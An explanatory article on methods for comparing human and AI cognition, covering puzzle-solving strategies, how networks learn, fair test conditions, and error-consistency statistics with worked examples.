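# Comparing how humans and AI systems learn and solve problems

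## What comparing human and machine cognition can show

Researchers compare human and machine cognition to learn how people and artificial systems reach their answers and how they acquire the ability to do so. This work draws on cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists and computer scientists. The artificial systems are mostly neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers give people and networks the same tasks and compare their scores, errors, response times and course of learning. They can also examine a network's internal workings.

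*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models with people on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles and people solved 73%.

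The solvers also had to state their rules, and here the models no longer resembled people. One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of a row, and a participant stated that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the grids as tables with a number for each colour, wrote a rule that finds the rarest numbers, sorts them and returns the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, where the top and bottom objects had to disappear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. Overall, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong rule or one that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's.

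The comparison has limits. People saw pictures while the model saw numbers, which can prompt sorting in a way that colours do not, and nobody has tested whether people would use the same approach with number tables. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. A stated rule may also differ from the procedure that produced the answer, although the model's grid followed from its rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined.

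Still, the case separates three questions that a single score conflates: whether two learners give the same answers, whether they use the same strategy (procedure for reaching answers), and whether they learned it in the same way.

Even "the same answers" is ambiguous, because two learners can have equal scores and fail on different items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on silhouettes. Of the 34 models that beat human accuracy, 30 matched people's errors less closely than people match one another's. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports more agreement between people and language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. People scored 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters solved. The paper takes this as evidence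 against plain memorisation, which would have produced near-perfect scores. It is weaker evidence for a shared strategy, because two solvers can find the same item hard for different reasons.

### Strategies and levels of description

Researchers describe a strategy by writing a cognitive model, an account of the steps a mind or machine takes to turn inputs into responses. The account is usually mathematical and is precise enough to predict behaviour. For example, a child subtracting in columns may always take the smaller digit from the larger. A model of this strategy writes |a − b| in each column, where a is the upper digit and b the lower. It predicts that the child will correctly answer 85 − 43 with 42, but will answer 52 − 38 with 26 instead of 14. A teacher who only counts marks learns that the child is weak at subtraction, while a teacher with the model can predict the exact wrong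 answers.

Most cognitive models also contain a few adjustable numbers, such as how fast a memory fades. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, say there are usually fewer than 20. Researchers typically fit these numbers to each participant's responses, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe as a way to probe the algorithms that underlie behaviour.

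A strategy is only one of the levels at which we can describe a system. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in his book *Vision* (1982). His earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had listed four. Marr used a cash register as his example, and the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explains it level by level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to language models.

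| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Which problem does the system solve? | Addition, where the order of the items makes no difference to the total | Predicting the next piece of a text |
| Algorithmic | With which representations and steps? | Add the last digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9 | Whatever representations and steps training has produced |
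| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Wires and transistors | Artificial neurons and the connections between them |

Strategies belong to the algorithmic level, and the computational level above does not determine them. Suppose Anna and Ben each have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Anna adds them one at a time, while Ben computes n(n + 1)/2. Both get 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n, so their answers cannot show who used which method. Their working times can, because Anna needs 99 additions for n = 100 and 999 for n = 1,000, while Ben needs three operations whatever n is. The encyclopedia OECS uses the term multiple realizability for this relation, in which different procedures can carry out the same function. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) write that an AI model can likewise use different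 representations, algorithms or ways of searching from those people use to solve the same task.

More often in practice, two procedures agree on the inputs someone has tried but differ on others. A learner who sees that (0, 0) gives 0 and (2, 2) gives 4 could learn either to add or to multiply. On (3, 3), adding gives 6 and multiplying gives 9.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result.

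Training adjusts the weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

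The rule a network learns can depend on its structure as well as its training data. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and outputs w × x. It is trained on one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The output is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. Further steps bring w to 3. The network has learned to triple its input, though nobody wrote that rule into it. Adding four also fits the example, and a network that outputs w + x would have learned that rule instead.

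Anyone can read off the procedure a network follows if it has only one weight. Modern networks have billions, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tuning so many weights automatically hides both what any single weight is for and the procedure they carry out together. Taylor and Taylor (2020) estimate in *Artificial cognition* that a person could not read all the weights of some ordinary image classifiers in 50 years.

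Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text, and then trained further for particular uses. The goal of pretraining can affect how they perform tasks unrelated to predicting text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Someone counting the letters one by one would have no reason to do so much worse with 29 than with 30.

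Because a large network can memorise its training examples, researchers test it on items they kept out of training. But this test is undemanding if the new items closely resemble the training examples. Ma and Peters cite networks that played Atari video games at or above human level but performed far worse when the objects on the screen were shifted by a few pixels.

All of this is in-weight learning, which gradually changes the stored connection strengths. Pretrained language models can also do in-context learning, in which they pick up a task from examples or instructions in the input while the stored strengths stay the same. If a user lists a few invented words with their meanings, the model can translate a sentence that contains them, but only while the list remains in the input.

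Researchers were puzzled about why training on ordinary text produces in-context learning. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist who works at the AI company Anthropic according to the Stanford Psychology Podcast's *Translating Cognitive Psychology to AI*, describes one answer in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. His colleague Stephanie Chan trained networks from scratch on artificial data and varied two properties found in natural language. A few words are very common while a great many are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. Together, the two properties were enough to produce in-context learning. A network can't readily memorise so many rare items, and the repetition makes it useful to look back at what came earlier.

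### How human learning differs

Unlike a network that starts from random weights, a participant enters the laboratory with a mind that evolution and individual development have already shaped, as Ma and Peters note. They suggest giving networks a comparable start by pretraining them on tasks like those people face in the world. In a reply to Lampinen's essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, one reader rejects pretraining as a substitute for evolution. The reader argues that many networks need orders of magnitude more data than a person does, which suggests that people have inborn structure the networks lack.

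Researchers can change how much data a model learns from. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears up to age 13. Feedback is harder to equalise. Shah and colleagues contrast a model's training on a large, fixed body of text with human learning, which happens through interaction and with the help of other people. A child can also apply one lesson in new ways. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, a child who has learned to skip can go on to skip backwards or around an object. So when a network and a person behave differently, the cause may be differences in their experience as much as in how they are built.

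Controlled experiments on networks show how much experience can matter. In a study that Lampinen describes, Felix Hill and colleagues taught artificial agents the same language and tested them on the same new word combinations, varying only the setting. Agents that learned in an interactive three-dimensional world handled the new combinations far better than agents that learned from still images.

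### Why the learning path is evidence

A learning path is the sequence of partial abilities, errors and strategies that a learner passes through before reaching its final performance, and it contains information that the final score does not. For example, a set of training pictures might show yellow bananas, red balls and a single yellow ball. Either colour or shape is enough to sort every picture except the yellow ball, which only shape sorts correctly. A learner that soon gets the other pictures right but keeps calling the yellow ball a banana has started with colour. It may later memorise the yellow ball as an exception and reach a perfect score while still sorting everything else by colour. A learner that uses shape gets the yellow ball right as early as the red ones. Both finish at 100%, but probably only the learner that relied on colour would get a green banana wrong.

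The path thus shows which patterns a learner prefers when the data allow several. These preferences determine how it handles inputs unlike those it has seen. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) similarly argues that human errors reveal assumptions that a count of right and wrong answers cannot.

Ma and Peters found that researchers comparing people and networks underuse learning trajectories, even though a network, unlike most hand-written cognitive models, produces one automatically. They can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and test each copy as they would test children of different ages. However, a resemblance between human and network trajectories is only a correlation. Shah and colleagues want experimenters to change the training data, their order or the network's design and see whether the trajectory changes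 as a theory predicts.

### Two aims, and an argument about methods

Some researchers make these comparisons because they want a model of the mind. Critics object that this replaces one black box with another. Ma and Peters answer that neural networks can handle tasks far too complex for hand-written models, sometimes find solutions nobody had thought of, and can be inspected. Shah and colleagues add that a close match with human behaviour explains little until researchers have compared several networks and found which features the match depends on.

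Other researchers want to understand the networks themselves. Taylor and Taylor point out that psychologists have studied a black box, the human mind, for some 150 years. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people's responses and subtracted one time from another to isolate hidden stages of processing. If choosing between two signals takes longer than reacting to one, for example, the difference estimates how long the choice takes. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue that research on networks is ready for the shift psychology made in the 1960s, from studying behaviour alone to studying mental representations.

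The value of a result depends on the aim of the comparison. A network that solves puzzles by sorting the numbers that represent colours is a poor model of the human mind, but a researcher who wants to understand the network has learned how it solves them.

Lampinen's argument concerns this second aim. He thinks building knowledge about the brain directly into AI has generally not been the most effective use of cognitive science. He has found its methods more useful: reducing a phenomenon to its essentials, designing experiments that rule out other explanations, and looking beyond overall accuracy. When he and his colleagues tested whether explanations help a language model learn from examples in its input, they also tried true statements that explained nothing, and the same explanations attached to the wrong problems. They needed these controls to show that the explanations themselves helped,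 and not just the extra text.

The current state of the field gives Lampinen some support. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as surprisingly powerful and notably unlike brains. But the article also notes that the only paper John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the digital computer was about nerve cells, so ideas about the brain have mattered a good deal in the past. Lampinen presents his list as personal experience, and it is best read as advice about where effort is worthwhile now.

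He also warns that a simplified description of a network can match it on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones where the network succeeds, or the reverse. Researchers therefore have reason to combine several kinds of evidence and to gather them in a sensible order. They start by setting fair test conditions, because performance under one set of conditions can misrepresent competence, which is what a system is able to do. They then check whether people and networks err on the same items, and fit cognitive models to find strategies that could have produced those errors. Next they compare learning curves, followed by the order in which abilities appear and the effect of teaching them in a different order. If several strategies still fit, researchers can distinguish between them using test items on which they predict different answers. After that, they can look inside the network for the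 procedure itself, as they have done for addition, and compare its internal representations with human judgements and brain activity. They can then use this evidence, along with the system's score, to predict how it will behave in new conditions and to plan how to test or control it.

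## Setting up a fair test

A score depends on the conditions of the test as well as on the person or machine taking it. Psychologists therefore distinguish between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to the study of language. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a long sentence may know the grammar but be unable to hold the whole sentence in memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines and argued that researchers comparing machines with people had largely neglected it.

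A failure can come from the test conditions. Babies may drop their toys because they lack control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give an example from an experimental language model that can process a text repeatedly before answering. The text described someone who put glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds. Its weights did not change, so the first answer reflected a limit on processing.

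A person or an AI system can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. A student may pass an exam by copying from a neighbour. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that identified skin cancers but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because pictures of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

Differences sometimes remain under fairer conditions. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which Firestone thinks makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

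### Instructions and practice

People in an experiment usually get instructions and practice trials, and often feedback. A language model may get only the test item, which researchers call zero-shot testing. A claim about grammar relied on a comparison with this mismatch.

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) studied sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man whom the dogs like holds are old". Each subject needs its own verb: the dogs like, the man holds, the keys are. To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to remember the plural "keys" across two other clauses. People outperformed language models on difficult sentences of this kind, which suggested that the models lacked something in their grammar.

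Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. He gave the models a prompt with a few examples, intended to match the orientation people had received. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

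Lampinen's result removes the main support for the claimed gap. However, the examples in the prompt could have helped either by clarifying the task or by teaching the models something about nesting on the spot. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing a prompt whose examples contain no nested clauses. If that prompt helps just as much, the models already had the grammar. In general, when a test lacks an introduction, a model's score starts low and jumps after one or two examples, while people's errors cluster in the first few trials.

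### Response format

People can know more than they can report. In an earlier study, researchers distorted spoken commands so that a speech-recognition program still accepted them but listeners heard noise. No listener could transcribe the commands, and the researchers concluded that nobody had understood them. Lepori and Firestone (*Can you hear me now?*, 2020) replaced transcription with easier tasks in five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. Listeners could tell distorted speech from the same recordings played backwards. They could also finish familiar phrases whose beginnings were distorted, and solve simple sums spoken in distorted speech.

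A test's format can restrict machines too. Many image classifiers can only output labels from a fixed list, and some label a pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. A person would describe the bars and swirls. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the classifier's labels, people picked the classifier's answer more often than chance. This is some evidence of shared perception, though agreement above chance can still be far from complete.

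With language models, researchers can either ask a question or read the probabilities inside the model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

To test whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", a researcher can check whether it assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The sentences differ in only one word, which largely rules out length and vocabulary as explanations for a difference in probability. The researcher can instead ask the model which of the two sentences is better English, but to answer correctly, the model must also interpret the question and report its own knowledge.

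*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting a model with reading the probabilities it assigns to words. The tests covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar, and used three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar cannot prove that a model lacks the grammar. They tried only three styles of prompt, without examples, and left out chat models because OpenAI did not disclose the probabilities, so the study does not estimate the gap in today's models.

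The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He thinks their behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that more time and resources cannot help them correct an error as they can help a person who has misread a sentence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence could lie in its probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. They add that giving a model examples in the prompt, or having it write out its reasoning before answering, can correct its errors. The glow-stick case is also evidence against Katzir's view, at least for models that can use extra processing.

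Demanding formats do not affect all models equally. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They compared writing an answer with choosing one, and judging sentences or predicting words on request with the corresponding probabilities. For the tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap between formats in log odds, where p is the share of correct answers:

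log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model scores 50% when it writes its own answers and 80% when it chooses from a list, the gap in log odds is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39. A rise from 90% to about 97% gives the same gap, because each percentage point counts for more in log odds near the top of the scale.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and statistical tests supported this in three of the four areas studied. The Pythia family of models mostly showed no such trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model at different points in training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding formats. A researcher using a demanding format could therefore mistake a model's growing skill with the format for the emergence of the ability being tested.

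An easy test format can also make a model look more capable than it is. In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The choice test compared only these two answers, and small models slightly favored the correct one. However, they much more strongly favored odd answers that were neither. The test therefore gave them credit for avoiding a typical human mistake, even though they would probably not have produced either number.

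### Time, memory and prior knowledge

A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. Theoretical work cited by Millière and Rathkopf shows that such a model cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation, as pen and paper help a student who cannot do a sum mentally. Researchers can also limit how many tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, and Muennighoff and colleagues raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions by allowing more. If scores keep rising as the limit is raised, the test is partly measuring the effect of the limit, as it would be if people had ten seconds for a puzzle that takes a minute.

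People also get tired and forget things. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies*, advise researchers to limit how much participants have to remember and to avoid tiring them unnecessarily, unless memory or fatigue is the subject of the study. Fatigue shows up as falling accuracy towards the end of a session. Randomising the order of items for each participant stops fatigue from always affecting the same items.

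Some limits come from the senses. Tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make the classifiers call a cat a dog, the changes had to add visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Part of the difference between people and classifiers therefore came from the eye, though Firestone warns that this may not explain every such case.

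Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. A driver looking for pedestrians knows where people tend to cross, while a program trained only to detect pedestrians lacks that general experience. If prior knowledge explains an advantage, the advantage should shrink when researchers replace familiar content with invented words or shapes. But this change can affect both people and models. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, reports that people and language models both tend to reason more accurately about familiar, plausible content. Researchers who compare learning curves face the separate problem of matching what people and networks learn from.

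Giving people and networks identical items does not guarantee a fair test. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs into ever smaller patches. People recognised an object almost perfectly down to a critical size and then suddenly failed, while networks got worse gradually. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people rely on discrete features and networks don't, but they had selected the patches using people's responses. In *Five Points to Check*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues selected patches using a network's responses instead, and the network's accuracy dropped as sharply as people's had. The original difference is therefore not evidence that only people recognise objects from discrete features. People and networks still needed different patches, so they differ in the features they find useful.

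### Whose performance counts as the human level

"Human level" can refer to very different groups. Cowley and colleagues found that prominent comparisons often omit how many people took part or how the researchers recruited them. One claim that a classifier had beaten people at labelling images compared it with only one person. Cowley and colleagues recommend a pilot study, attention checks, a measure of how much participants differ, and a deliberate choice between novices and experts. Members of the research team should not serve as participants.

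Excluding people who fail an attention check keeps careless clicking from lowering the human score, but strict exclusions can leave an unusually able group. Lepori and Firestone therefore also analysed their data without exclusions. On average 77% of their participants had passed the checks, and every result held for the full sample. Payment can affect the score too. Participants on a flat fee earn more per hour by giving up quickly on hard items, whereas a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to keep trying.

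The scoring rule can matter even more. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave 800 puzzles from ARC, the collection that ConceptARC is modelled on, to 1,729 people recruited online. People averaged 64.2% on the 400 puzzles of the evaluation set. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. A model that scores 80% on the evaluation set would therefore beat the average participant but fall well short of what people can solve collectively.

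Some benchmarks have an answer key but no human baseline. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked the keys of nine benchmarks on social and moral judgement, humour and similar subjects. They drew 30 items from each and asked 117 people to rate every answer option on a scale from 0 to 100. People agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The key labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Part of the disagreement may come from the format, since the benchmarks require a choice and the participants gave ratings.

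Ying and colleagues make five recommendations. The most basic is to judge how human-like a system is by comparing it with data from an adequate sample of people. They also criticise benchmarks for using artificially simple tasks and for ignoring how much people vary and how uncertain they are. Their advice is about testing for human-like behaviour, which means responding as people do, including their errors and doubts. Human-level performance only requires matching people's accuracy, so copying human errors would be no advantage in a test of mathematical proof.

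### Repeated runs and items seen before

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Millière recommends collecting several for each item. A single run can't distinguish a model that solves an item every time from one that solves it 60% of the time. Extra attempts can also hide this difference if one success is enough to count the item as solved. A model with a 60% chance per attempt has a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. It would score much higher than people who had one attempt each, even if they also had a 60% chance.

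The order of answer options can also affect results. Hu and Levy presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for "1" over "2" would not be mistaken for knowledge. Fifty runs of one model are not equivalent to fifty participants, because they show how much one system varies but not how individuals differ.

Another problem is contamination, where test items or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This happens easily with tests published on the internet. Hu and Levy guarded against it by using 222 passages from March 2023 news articles, which were unlikely to have been in their models' training data.

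Contamination typically appears as higher scores on published items than on new items of the same kind. The new items may simply be harder, so researchers should give both sets to people who have seen neither. Comparisons between two formats may be less vulnerable to contamination. Hu and Frank used some published items but had no strong reason to expect contamination to help one format more than the other.

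A lower score on altered items can also reveal a strategy that never generalised. In a false-belief task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the solver must say where the owner will look for it. Michal Kosinski suggested in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks that still required inferring a false belief, and the model failed. Its earlier success was therefore weak evidence that it could reason about beliefs in general, whether or not it had seen the original stories.

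### Anthropocentric bias and the opposite worry

Researchers readily suspect that a model's success doesn't reflect real ability, but less often ask whether its failure is misleading. Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a sign of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards to judge machines. They describe two forms. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different procedure from people's. They argue that a network that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it fails on new sums, but that a network with a general method of addition can, even if no person would use that method.

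The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already named a related mistake, anthropofabulation, which is scoring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses it in the case of neural networks. Using a benchmark's answer key as the human standard can lead to this mistake when people agree with the key only 70% of the time.

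Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point for defining thinking in language, but they reject any definition that requires the details of human thought, because no experiment could then show that a machine had the ability. This responds to the possible objection that human thought is the only possible standard because it is the only undisputed example.

Correcting for this bias is also risky, since generous conditions can supply the ability a test is meant to measure. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it is to decide which conditions are fair. In a typical problem, if ABC becomes ABD, then MNO should become MNP. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, so that the letter after R might be A, and took this as evidence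 against a general ability to form analogies. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly unless they can run a computer program.

Millière and Rathkopf note that people must also keep track of positions, but can look back at the printed alphabet. They consider a demand a distraction if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Counting fits this description if the ability is seeing that two changes are alike, but not if it is solving the whole problem unaided, because the program would then do part of the work. Researchers can test counting separately by asking the model which letter comes two places after R in the shuffled alphabet. If the model answers reliably but still fails the analogies, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failures.

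Hu and Frank distinguish a test's difficulty from its task demands. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the sum in a story adds demands other than arithmetic. Removing the story makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic. Supplying an intermediate result would make the test easier, but success would then be weaker evidence of arithmetic ability.

### A checklist before testing

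- Write down the ability to be tested, and which aids would supply part of it.
- Give people and models comparable instructions, examples and feedback.
- Try at least two response formats, and read a model's probabilities where they are available.
- Report the time, attempts, tools and computation allowed on each side.
- Check whether familiar content or the way the items were selected favours one side.
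- Describe the human sample, its payment, the exclusions and the scoring rule.
- Run each model several times and vary the order of the answer options.
- Include new items, and confirm with people that they are no harder than the published ones.

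## Measuring agreement beyond accuracy

Two solvers who each get 80 of 100 items right may have missed the same 20 items or entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to tell these cases apart. It measures how much two systems' errors overlap, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

To calculate it, researchers mark each answer as right or wrong and count the items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. The share of such items is the observed agreement. Some agreement would arise even if the solvers had nothing in common, because two accurate solvers are bound to be right together on many items. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is:

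expected = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers also use to compare two raters:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two solvers are each 80% accurate, their expected agreement by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 74% of the items, κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19. Out of 100 items, they both miss 7, whereas independent solvers would both miss about 4. Kappa is 1 if two solvers miss exactly the same items, about 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

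### What shared errors reveal about strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Column subtraction illustrates why they are not sufficient. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 52 − 38 with 26. Another child, who borrows a ten but forgets to remove it from the tens column, answers 24. Both fail on every problem that requires borrowing and on no others, so kappa is 1 even though they follow different procedures.

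Kappa does not capture this difference because it treats all wrong answers alike. Goel and colleagues developed a variant for comparing language models that also compares the wrong answers themselves, as Klein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

Two learners can share a strategy without making similar errors. For example, two children who both subtract correctly, apart from random slips, will slip on different problems, and their kappa will be near 0. A low kappa therefore counts against a shared strategy only if the errors are systematic. Researchers can check this by calculating kappa between pairs of people. If people agree well with one another but not with a network, random human slips cannot fully explain the low kappa between people and the network.

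### Networks and people on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, image classifiers that detect small patterns in a picture and combine them into larger ones. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

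On these pictures, kappa averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066, and its errors were far closer to ResNet-50's (0.711) than to any person's. The networks also agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs differed considerably. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies. The gap varied by type of image, and on silhouettes the networks that were better at classifying ordinary photographs also made more human-like errors.

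Those networks are now old, and part of the gap came from kappa itself, which cannot be high when two solvers differ greatly in accuracy. If a network gets 95% of items right and a person 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of the items, which happens when the person misses every item the network misses. The agreement expected by chance is 59%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.15. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to be closer to one another in accuracy than to a network, so human pairs can usually reach a higher kappa.

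*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a smaller gap when it compared networks with decisions decoded from monkeys' brain activity, with a kappa of 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.22 between monkeys. The paper attributes the low human–network values from 2020 at least partly to differences in accuracy, and the very high values between networks to shared biases in their decisions. For example, two networks that both label unclear pictures "dog" will misclassify the same cats, even if they have little else in common.

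Later models have come closer to matching people's errors. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 models with people on distorted photographs. The model with the most human-like errors was trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with captions, but people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Klein and colleagues' warning about accuracy also applies to models that are more accurate than people, like those in *More Accurate, Less Human*. Such models may look less human simply because they make fewer errors.

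### How precise is a kappa value?

A few items can change kappa noticeably, yet researchers used to report it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by bootstrapping. They draw 400 items at random from a 400-item test, with repeats allowed, and recalculate kappa. They do this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. With 400 items, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 comparison.

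The difference between people and models survived the reanalysis because the comparison averaged over many sets of pictures. The ranking of the models held up less well, because each model's uncertainty interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second in error consistency. Showing that one network is more human-like than another therefore takes much more data than showing that both differ from people.

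Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa as a rate of copying between two equally accurate solvers. If one solver copied some of the other's outcomes and answered independently the rest of the time, kappa is the share it would have to copy to produce their observed agreement. In the example above, one solver would copy 19% of the outcomes, and the remaining 81% would match at the chance rate of 68%, giving the observed agreement of 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.68 ≈ 0.74. The copying is hypothetical, but it makes kappa more concrete and lets researchers simulate an experiment before they run it.

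The interpretation also holds for models of any accuracy if people get exactly half the items right. In practice, Klein and colleagues advise aiming for about 75% accuracy, which keeps participants motivated, and never more than 90%. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per solver.

### Graded judgements

Kappa requires right and wrong answers, but many questions psychologists ask have none, such as how much blame a driver deserves on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare a model with people on such questions, researchers often average the human ratings for each item, do the same for the model's ratings over several runs, and correlate the two sets of averages. The square of the correlation, R², is the share of the variation in the human averages that a straight-line function of the model's averages can account for.

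R² shows whether a model's judgements vary from item to item as people's do, but it doesn't measure whether their levels match. If people give three drivers 40, 60 and 80 points of blame and a model gives them 10, 20 and 30, R² is 1. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a model that gave the same drivers 30, 20 and 10 points would score 1 too. Plotting the averages reveals both problems, while reporting the correlation before squaring it reveals only the reversed order.

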